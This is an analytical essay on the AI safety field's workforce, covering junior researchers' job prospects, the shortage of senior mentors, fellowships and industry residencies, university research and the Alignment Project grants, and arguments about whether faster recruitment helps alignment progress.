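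| Uncounted employers double the number of openings | 372 | 1,000–1,250 | about 3 |

Three to one is still a surplus, and people who never did a fellowship compete for the same jobs. But a newcomer with average chances would have *p* at about 0.33 if a third of candidates find work, compared with 0.05 if a twentieth do. With the payoffs used earlier, a stipend that lowers the threshold to 0.14 would be enough at 0.33 but not at 0.05.

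The careers of MATS fellows also suggest that the true ratio is towards the lower end. MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If 400 people had finished by then, 300 of them would be in the field, equal to half of the survey's technical workforce of 600. Some of them work in governance or computer security, and some live on grants, but it is hard to believe that one programme's graduates make up so much of the field, so the 600 is probably too low. However, MATS graduates have the best-known fellowship on their CVs, and someone who has finished a part-time remote programme will have worse odds of finding a position.

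### The jobs employers cannot fill

Employers also complain of a shortage, but mostly of senior researchers. In the 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025, employers and funders described plenty of talented junior researchers and very few senior people able to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, and an organisation that grows too fast soon reaches that limit even when it has the money to hire.

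A small example with invented numbers shows why such an employer becomes extremely selective. Count a senior researcher's year of work as 1. A junior hire who turns out well adds 0.4 in the first year, and supervision takes 0.3 of the senior's time whether the hire turns out well or not. If the chance of success is 70%, the expected result is

0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.02,

so the organisation gets slightly more done without the junior, even if a donor pays the whole salary. At 90% the result is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.06, and hiring makes sense. Someone who adds 0.8 and needs only 0.05 of the senior's time is worth 0.51 even at 70%.

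This fits what employers told Teichman about references. They trust a recommendation from a colleague they know, or their own experience of working with someone, far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Such a recommendation can raise an employer's confidence from 70% to 90%. Ordinary academic references do little to raise it because, as one complaint put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A physicist or mathematician from outside the field usually has excellent references from people the employer has never heard of. Even a fellowship may not be enough, since some employers said that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

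The example stops after a year, and a junior who needs a lot of help in the first year may need hardly any in the second. This is Hobbhahn's point about investment. An employer can train people if it has secure funding for five years, but not if it has to impress its funder within twelve months. Longer grants might therefore create junior posts without more mentors.

AI tools make a junior hire's first year look worse. In Teichman's interviews, employers said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out experiments and more people who could choose the right ones. Most of the technical organisations also expected researchers who open up new lines of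 work to become more valuable within two years. This may help accomplished people from other fields, who have practised that kind of judgement for years, though not on AI.

Employers also lack several kinds of staff whom research fellowships do little to train. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* singles out research managers, who need not be outstanding researchers, and senior operations staff. A good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, but the post may stay empty because most candidates are either juniors who care about AI safety or experienced managers who don't. Very few programmes teach information security, though nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for it.

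The same small field can therefore have a shortage of supervisors and, partly as a result, a surplus of people who could do research under supervision.

Some of the shortage may also come from where employers look. The review claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the author agreed that such people exist but said they are very hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't mention field-building. Another commenter found the claim astounding, given that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in this kind of work. The review also notes that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, even though some accept under 3% of applicants. Either most applicants are much weaker than the low acceptance rates would lead one to expect, or selectors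 would rather leave a place empty than risk a mistake. Both are probably true to some extent, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Much of this evidence comes from a few people. Teichman's interviews provided impressions, not quantitative data. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written by someone who had been in the field for four months, says that most of its sections lean heavily on Kidd and MATS. MATS has an interest in the market for its graduates, but the report that employers struggle to take on more juniors is easier to believe because it does little to promote a programme that trains them.

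### Where the mentors might come from

Hobbhahn had heard the objection that mentors were the real bottleneck, and he answered that "great mentors don't fall from the sky". People become mentors by mentoring, and he thought many fairly junior people would already do it well, especially those who had managed teams in other industries. Many capable mentors also had comfortable jobs at AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give both groups a place to mentor.

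MATS's own figures partly support him. According to Kidd, applications to mentor at MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, and MATS went from accepting all of them in summer 2022 to accepting 27% for winter 2026. So plenty of people want to mentor, but MATS asks for a minimum of only about an hour a week per fellow for three months, and it supplies research managers who do much of the rest. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has mentored around 60 MATS fellows while holding a job. An employer needs someone to be responsible for a junior colleague every day for years, and far fewer people may be willing to do that at a small nonprofit.

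Kidd argues that people who build organisations are the scarcest. By his figures, mentor applications grew 50% a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 25%. At those rates, the number of would-be mentors per working researcher doubles roughly every four years. His 25% is roughly consistent with the 2025 survey's 21%.

Kidd thinks the field discourages founders in several ways. Researchers get more status than people who run things, and often better pay and better access to offices and advisers. The people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, which suits them poorly to starting companies. Some grantmakers have deliberately kept young organisations small. He wants funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they would like to see. He also wants careers advisers to treat founding as a normal option. He describes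 much of this as "hot takes" and acknowledges his conflict of interest.

A critic in the comments agreed that more people should found organisations but considered Kidd's reasons weak. The critic wrote that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the larger nonprofits can already absorb plenty of people if the goal is simply to employ more. The critic also thought that a young founder without a strong view of the problem would probably drift towards whatever sells, such as training environments for AI companies, and that these would do more harm than good. Kidd replied that he knew of two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. The critic answered that selling training environments had only recently become profitable.

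*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence either way on whether there are too few founders. It guessed that the field could use more, but that it might already have enough and lack the infrastructure to support them. If so, raising the status of founders would mainly produce more proposals for the same few grantmakers to read. The argument for creating positions is stronger for people who can already lead, and the most direct way to get them is to hire from other fields.

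### A post for senior outsiders

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened the Anthropic Residency, a programme for people who have led ambitious technical work and want to move into making AI safe and beneficial. Examples include professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers (Anthropic, 2026). Applicants need no background in machine learning. Applications for the first round closed on 22 November.

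Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months. Each works on a problem that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, and receives a mentor, a computing budget, access to frontier models and time for study. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 a year ($3,850 a week) for Anthropic's ordinary fellows. A resident's salary would more than replace most professors' lost income, and anyone who can take a sabbatical or six weeks of leave could try the residency without resigning.

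Anthropic's reasoning is close to what employers told Teichman. Anthropic says that as AI systems improve, the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more, and that senior people in quantitative fields often have that ability already. Many of its own senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. An earlier Anthropic residency, listed as *Resident*, offered 6 to 12 months to people from other fields who wanted to get into machine learning. The new programme is shorter and aimed at people much further into their careers.

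If it works, the Residency could add mentors without the usual wait for junior researchers to gain experience. A professor who has supervised twenty doctoral students knows how to supervise and mainly has to learn the subject. It is uncertain whether six months is enough for that, and six weeks seems very short, since people who already know machine learning often need most of a year to finish their first alignment paper.

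The Residency also provides only half of what the positions-first view asks for. It is well paid but temporary, and a resident who wants to stay in the field must still find a permanent job. Anthropic says it aims for every resident to be able to continue full-time in "AI research", at Anthropic or elsewhere, but that category is broader than safety research. Most of Anthropic's full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco. Someone with a tenured chair and children at school in another country may enjoy the six months and then go home, which is reasonable for them but leaves the field with no new mentor.

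Anthropic has a separate post for philosophers, economists, lawyers and cognitive scientists. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience in such subjects. Fellows test and improve how well the company's model, Claude, reasons in their discipline. Some of this work may help with alignment, but much of it is ordinary product improvement, so the post brings people from adjacent fields into an AI company but not necessarily into alignment.

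### Dependence on AI companies

No nonprofit in the field pays its residents at that rate, and the same few companies offer many of the other openings. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and its listing for 2026 said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. If that share held for all 200, Anthropic would have made about 80 offers, while the whole technical field adds 126 places a year by the survey's estimate. The comparison is rough, because some of the offers may not be for safety work and not everyone accepts.

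The companies also influence what people learn before they apply for jobs. The largest stream at MATS starts with a session run by Anthropic, in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch projects and fellows choose among them. Fellows in that stream often go on to work at those organisations. They get excellent mentors, but researchers whose ideas don't interest an AI company may have a harder time finding someone to work with.

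Companies recruit experienced people from the rest of the field too. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying the likely effects of advanced AI, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) discusses whether people who care about safety should work at such companies at all.

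There is a strong practical argument for doing some safety work inside AI companies. Employers told Teichman that turning a safety technique into something that works in a real product is a separate job from inventing it. Engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions or writing code, and they cannot study this outside the companies. But the companies fill most of these jobs from their existing engineering staff, so a fellowship is a poor way to get one. Some larger employers could also hire more people if not for internal limits on headcount.

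A researcher who depends on a company for a job also depends on it for the freedom to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this, and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. They also wrote that they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Whoever is right, a physicist deciding whether to give up a tenured post for a job at an AI company has good reason to compare how easily each employer can dismiss someone.

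The day before OpenAI announced the firings, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). These staff are often the experienced supervisors whom small organisations cannot find. If fifty of them left and each supervised three juniors, they would make room for 150 newcomers, more than the technical field adds in a year by the survey's figures. But they would first need fifty senior posts outside the companies, where most employers are tiny. Funders who agree with Bengio would therefore have to create those posts before asking anyone to resign.

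## The case for alignment work inside established fields

If a computer science professor with a secure post and four doctoral students take up a question in alignment, the field gains five researchers without any new dedicated positions. People who want to bring alignment to established fields therefore think that the stand-off between researchers and funders arises partly from counting only dedicated jobs.

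How far this helps depends on how many such researchers there are, and on whether their work contributes much to alignment.

### Leech's estimate of 2020

Few researchers were dedicated to alignment when Gavin Leech wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Leech counted 94 people with recent posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time. Leech also estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If one in a hundred of them did relevant work, they would easily outnumber the dedicated researchers.

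To estimate the relevant share, Leech split AI research into work on capabilities, which makes up a share *C* of the total, and work on the safety of current systems, which makes up a share *S*. Some capabilities work also makes current systems safer (*CS*), and some work on the safety of current systems will also help to control far more advanced ones (*SL*). The relevant share of all AI research is then

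(*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

With invented values of 90% for *C*, 3% for *S*, and 10% for both *CS* and *SL*, the relevant share is 0.009 + 0.003 = 1.2%, or 1,080 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at alignment, so the 1,080 would equal 216 dedicated researchers. That is about twice the 110 or so who appeared in a review of the field's work in 2019. But if *SL* is 1%, the 216 becomes 22, because the result is proportional to *SL*. Nobody had measured *SL*, and Leech had little confidence in the particular numbers.

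The replies mostly addressed this point. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave Leech a roughly 30% chance of being about right. He thought that alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value. In the example above, that would make the 1,080 academics equivalent to 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. Another commenter objected that the same reasoning makes almost any problem look less neglected. Universities employ many people who study animals, for instance, but few of them work on animal welfare.

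Leech's own examples did little to support the case. Leech listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Leech then named two pieces of dedicated alignment work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine.

Leech's other claim, which is easier to check, was a forecast that if trends continued, universities would do more and more safety research and might eventually dwarf the dedicated field.

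### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It used a language model to assign each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four categories: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
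|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold. The conferences also grew a great deal, so the 25-fold increase in safety papers' share of the total is a better measure of the change.

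The published classification includes its rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper. It gives no error rate, and it describes the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics, such as models that make things up, as fuzzy. The 2019 figures put a rough limit on false positives. Even if all nine of that year's safety papers were mistakes, the model wrongly flagged only 0.33% of that year's papers, and the same rate would produce about 40 mistakes among the 999 papers classified as safety in 2026. The real number is probably higher, because borderline topics have become much more common, but the classifier would have to be far less accurate in recent years to produce this trend by itself.

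A further search of the full texts checked for ties to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable texts did, or 16%. The search's makers estimate that it misses about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the figure only to about 17%. So more than four fifths of the papers came from people with no visible connection to the dedicated field. Some of them work for technology companies rather than universities, but Leech's forecast has held up well, at least for the number of papers.

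It is less clear how many people have moved into the subject for good. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers had 20,690 authors, and only 22% of them had written more than one. Some of the others will have been newcomers who have since written a second paper, but many probably helped with one project and returned to their usual work.

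The topics also differ from those dedicated researchers choose. Interpretability, training methods for alignment, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the 2,328 safety papers in the classification. Only nine papers are on AI control and five on model organisms, although both are common topics in the fellowships. These counts are low partly because dedicated researchers often publish preprints, workshop papers or blog posts, which the classification doesn't cover.

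### Why machine learning researchers came

David Krueger was surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, because it offers the kind of novel, fundamental problems that scientists usually love. In his account, researchers took up alignment because its methods turned out to be useful for language models.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had many of the abilities of today's models, but getting it to use them took specialised skill. This was therefore a practical problem, with a lot of money at stake. Researchers developed methods such as reward modelling, in which a second network learns to predict people's ratings and its predictions guide the model's training. Krueger remembers a phase when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time, as had happened with deep learning. Within a few years almost everyone agreed that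 there was an alignment problem, though most still did not think it could lead to human extinction.

Krueger dates the surge of interest from 2020, but safety's share of conference papers stayed at 1.5% or below until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year. The big increase in published work therefore came later than his date, but it still fits his explanation, because it came after ChatGPT had made it obvious how valuable these methods were.

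If usefulness brought most of these researchers in, they will tend to work on the parts of alignment that make products better. Krueger had done early work on reward modelling, and he thought such methods did little to show whether an AI system could be trusted. He worried about what he calls a "ditch of danger", in which alignment works well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough to make it safe. But from 2021 onwards, he noticed that professors as experienced as he was had begun to ask him what they should do about the risk of extinction. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some people who came for practical reasons, or had ignored the subject, later became concerned about the larger problem.

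Complexity theorists and economists usually aren't trying to improve a language model, so there is little reason to expect this process to reach their fields without help.

### Stating the problem in another field's terms

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to provide that help. Its *Our priority research areas* divides the research agenda into questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own area. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives economists the task of finding incentives that lead AI agents with their own goals to settle on behaviour people want. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* proposes that cryptographers try to prove limits on what an AI system could hide from its overseers.

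An alignment problem can sometimes be restated as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a verifier with little computing power can check the claims of a much more powerful prover. The verifier asks unpredictable questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when a person or a weaker AI system has to supervise a more capable one. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites theorists to find out when such supervision can be guaranteed to work and when no guarantee is possible. They can start without learning to train a neural network. Researchers still need experiments to establish whether a real language model behaves like the prover in the theorem.

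The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also invited users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to a three-day meeting in London in October 2025 (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He said he wanted people who had not worked on safety before, and offered some help with travel. They could use their skills to verify the software on which safety depends and to check mathematical results about safety. The only person who replied in the thread wondered why complexity theory was relevant, so the connection was not obvious to everyone, even in this audience.

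The idea of recruiting through well-defined problems predates the institute. PabloAMC (2022), in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued that vagueness was keeping away extraordinary researchers who already thought the problem important. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla suggested that the dedicated community create an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that helped launch deep learning, and let academics find the winning method. Lukas Gloor warned that if the concrete problems are too watered down, solving them won't solve alignment and will mislead people into thinking alignment is easy. Both may be right, and if so, the scarce skill is writing problems that are precise enough for outsiders to work on but still close to the real difficulty.

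### The Alignment Project

Researchers need funding as well as a good problem statement. In July 2025 UK AISI and a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research in any discipline, with a little over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year at around $12 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

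According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and supported 60. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, not much higher than the 5.7% acceptance rate at MATS in summer 2026. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak or off-topic, but they and the successful ones came from more than six times as many institutions as there are employers in the 2025 survey of technical AI safety, so interest in alignment extends well beyond the places with dedicated positions.

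Two of the projects show what established fields can offer. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on the design of rules and information. They and their colleagues are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what changes when a designer can decide what the system remembers. Economists have long studied people who conceal information, but nobody can make a person forget it. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a method of training neural networks based on the conservation of energy in physics. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's training methods will reach. The outcomes of the Stanford method should follow a known probability distribution, which might help developers steer training towards safer models.

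A third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI systems, so some of the money goes to the dedicated alignment field.

The awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average £450,000, with £27 million divided among 60 projects. Shortlisted applicants spent about three weeks improving their proposals with a researcher from the institute, who had no vote in the final decision. Once a project is running, grantees and the institute typically speak once a month. This may be a sensible use of scarce mentors, because an established professor needs advice about alignment but already knows how to run a research project.

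The detailed terms, in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), suit people who are already settled:

- The grant agreement is with the researcher's university, and it ends if the researcher moves to another one.
- The lead applicant needs an employment contract for the whole project. Doctoral students can receive money from the grant but cannot usually lead.
- Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, and the fund does not intend to pay for a full four-year doctorate.
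- The fund does not cover training, and career changers without evidence of relevant work are less likely to succeed.

The hypothetical physicist who went from Iliad to ARENA and MATS could not have led one of these projects after leaving her university, but her old professor could have led one and paid her to work on it. To take on a new doctoral student as well, the professor would have had to find other money for the student's last two years. That would be easier if the fund ran regularly, and few professors will rebuild a research group around funding that may be offered only once. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer in its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expects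 to offer other academic grants.

Some of the people who ran the fund are now creating dedicated positions themselves. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, the interpretability group, to found a nonprofit. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* sets a target of 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years. One of the founders, Daniel Murfet, had already left a tenured post to work on alignment. The founders expect great research to continue in universities, but they also want a critical mass of people working closely together with plenty of computing power. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that they will pay well above academic norms. At the Alignment Project's average award, Coefficient Giving's $160 million would pay for more than 250 university projects. The funder seems to expect one large team to achieve more than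 that many scattered projects, or at least to think the field needs such a team more at present.

### Publishing, suspicion and insularity

Academics have to publish, usually in venues their own discipline respects. In the discussion of PabloAMC's essay, Simon Skade argued that this pushes them towards current AI systems and problems that are quick to solve, and away from the core difficulties. PabloAMC thought this exaggerated, and would rather accept some distortion than remain unable to measure progress. Researchers may also be penalised for changing topic, and those without tenure are less able to take that risk.

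Many members of the dedicated field, by contrast, find academic venues too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, they tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

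Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how newcomers to mechanistic interpretability frustrate language-processing researchers by ignoring the academic literature and reinventing its methods. A professor who sees people in another field present a familiar technique as a discovery is unlikely to think well of that field.

Many academics were suspicious of alignment research at first. The field's early ideas came largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the online communities around them, and much of its money has come from donors with ties to effective altruism. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the academics' wariness to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She also told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so the suspicion no longer keeps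 students away. The suspicion may matter more for senior people, whom the field needs most.

The division is clearest between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the harms AI systems already cause. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now, and some safety researchers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. These disagreements may make ethics researchers harder to recruit, even though Leech counted parts of their work on fairness as relevant to alignment.

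Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection and linked those who had written together. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were within safety or within ethics. They then traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 58% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors.

The concentration in the second figure comes mostly from a few people having a great many co-authors, not from anything special about safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the gap is far from complete, because about half of the 4,564 authors had work that matched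 keywords from both sides.

Efforts to bring safety and ethics researchers together have had limited success so far. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from the two groups and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through a conference meant for both. One interviewee found that the attempts to connect the groups "didn't quite work this year", and another thought the event still leaned towards safety because the safety groups have the money. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Most participants had chosen to attend an interdisciplinary conference, so the rest of the field is probably more divided than the survey suggests.

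Money also limits which methods researchers from other fields can bring. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI. A psychologist who moves into alignment with a small budget may therefore end up testing language models instead of studying people. The Alignment Project's larger grants could pay for a $300,000 study, but few other sources of funding for alignment research at universities are as generous.

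### How much of it is relabelling

Sceptics suspect that much of the new academic work is old work under a new name. In the same 2022 discussion, Steven Byrnes predicted that if a donor endowed a university chair in AI safety, the university would take the money, carry on as before and "shoehorn" the right words into its press releases. He didn't worry about this with grants for particular projects, which funders can judge on their merits. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe later described a real example of the incentive, in which some language-processing researchers embraced the label "mechanistic interpretability" partly because students were looking for advisers and funders were looking for people to fund.

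The conference counts are a partial test of whether relabelling explains the growth in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. It is hard to believe that relabelling accounts for all of the roughly 960 extra papers. It could well account for a few hundred, because the language model judged papers by their titles and abstracts, where authors can describe the same experiment as a contribution to safety or to accuracy.

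The topics help a little in separating new work from relabelled work. The 142 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and monitoring (6% of the total) cannot simply be old work renamed, because these topics hardly existed at these conferences before language models took off. Adversarial robustness accounts for 13% and is the most obvious candidate for relabelling, since it was already the largest topic in 2020–2022. Most of the rest falls in between, applying familiar methods to new models.

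A useful test of whether a single project is alignment work is what the researchers would count as failure. Silverstein and a colleague had developed their training method before the grant, and part of the project is to find out whether it makes training faster and models better, which any developer would like to know. With that part alone, the grant would have paid for ordinary machine learning. But they also plan to test whether the method can steer a model away from misaligned solutions, and finding that it can't would be a result about alignment.

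Relabelling also happens in the other direction. One doctoral student interviewed by Bo and colleagues had an adviser interested only in better benchmark scores and more capable AI. The student planned to work on the social questions that seemed important while "making it still look like an AI research PhD". A classifier based on titles and abstracts may well label such work as capabilities research, and a survey of dedicated positions would miss the student.

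## The case against faster recruitment

Training programmes, new positions and university grants all put more people to work on alignment. Some people in the field doubt that this brings a solution closer, and a few think it makes matters worse. They have four reasons, each independent of the others.

### Newcomers choose problems they can solve

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth uses two imaginary graduates who join a programme such as MATS to explain how a field gets into this state. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people use to check on it have been tampered with. After a few months she understands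 why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their claims. He has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, without anyone having to decide whether his problem matters more than Alice's.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and after six months 4% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones have produced results. If funders renew only the people with results, 2 remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50% to 6% after one round of renewals.

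With 200 newcomers, though, four people would remain on hard problems instead of two, so this kind of selection makes recruitment wasteful but not harmful. Recruitment would do harm only if the 60 people on easy problems hindered the four, and Wentworth thinks they do. He describes a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the central difficulty, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Her friends treat the easier work as useful, which is enough to encourage her, and she will have more friends like this if there are more people like Bob.

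Published papers provide a partial test. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, mainly to show how little AI safety research deals with racial harm. The most theoretical group of safety topics is agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 (about six of 34 papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight of 1,282). Silva marks shares as unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, which includes 2020. The 95% confidence interval for the 2020 share runs from about 8% to 34%, but even the low end is far above the 2025 share.

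Theory's share did fall, but the number of theory papers hardly changed. The share fell because almost all the newcomers to these conferences chose other topics, as Wentworth's account of newcomers predicts, and not because theorists were driven out. Most newcomers worked on attacking, constraining and testing language models, and the groups of topics that cover such work rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers. The count leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, so it probably misses a good deal of theory.

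Recruitment may not have caused the shift, either. *PSA*, a 2026 post, argues that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems. A commenter on the post offered an explanation for the slump in theory. Five years earlier, many people had assumed that human-level AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which might also show how to steer it. Companies instead got most of the way to human-level AI with data, computing power and trial and error, and it became hard to see where an abstract theory would fit. If that is right, research topics would have changed in much the same way without recruitment.

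Wentworth's critics mostly reply that the easier problems may be the right ones to work on. A later reviewer of the post called much of what it condemns "correct prioritization by tractability", and added that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway. Others pointed out that many specialists in language processing had dismissed language models as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, and had been badly wrong about what was progress. The longest reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, and argued that incremental research on supervision, interpretability and honesty will probably remain important as AI systems improve. Its writer also valued theory, and considered the Alignment Research Center's work some of the most promising in the field.

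Wentworth answered that the amount of poor work worried him less than its popularity. He partly exempted interpretability, which he thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times the time it seems to have. Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count, with 761 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. By Wentworth's standard, about a third of published safety research is therefore in one of the healthier areas, though he expects progress there to be too slow.

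Even if Wentworth is right about everything, his argument is for recruiting different people. He blames effective altruism student groups for bringing in fairly ordinary science undergraduates, and thinks it takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc to see a way into the hard problems. He gives attendees of the ILIAD conference as an example of suitable people, although one of its organisers called blanket dismissals of other alignment research silly. Another commenter thought that a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more than a physicist's ability. Both qualities are hard to reward in a 12-week fellowship that ends with a poster. His argument therefore supports longer grants for fewer, more experienced people, which is close to what people who want to create positions before recruiting more researchers already favour.

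### Researchers with different ideas do not add up

Nate Soares of MIRI observes that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in anything like a quarter of the time. This worry would remain even if every newcomer were brilliant and chose a central problem. Each new person with the vision to lead research has tended to set off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, whose ideas the Alignment Research Center pursues, do not speed each other up, and Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either of them. Soares guesses that assistants and good operations staff might double one leader's pace, but he has tried and failed to get several capable leaders to push in the same direction.

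He illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach works, but only after 30 years of study. The first success then comes 30 years after the first leader started, no matter how many others join.

The result depends on every approach taking the same fixed time. One critic suggested treating the time as random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 30 years. The first of *n* independent approaches then succeeds after 30/*n* years on average, the same time *n* researchers would need if they could divide a single 30-year project among themselves with no loss of efficiency.

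Real research probably lies somewhere between the two. Suppose that any approach needs at least *m* years, followed by a random wait that averages 30 − *m* years. The average time until the first success is then

*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*.

The table gives this average in years.

| Minimum time for any approach | 1 approach | 10 approaches | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 30 | 12 | 10.2 |
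| 20 years | 30 | 21 | 20.1 |
| 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the minimum time is ten years, going from one approach to ten saves 18 years, and going from ten to a hundred saves less than two more. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger against expanding a field that already has many independent approaches than against starting a field.

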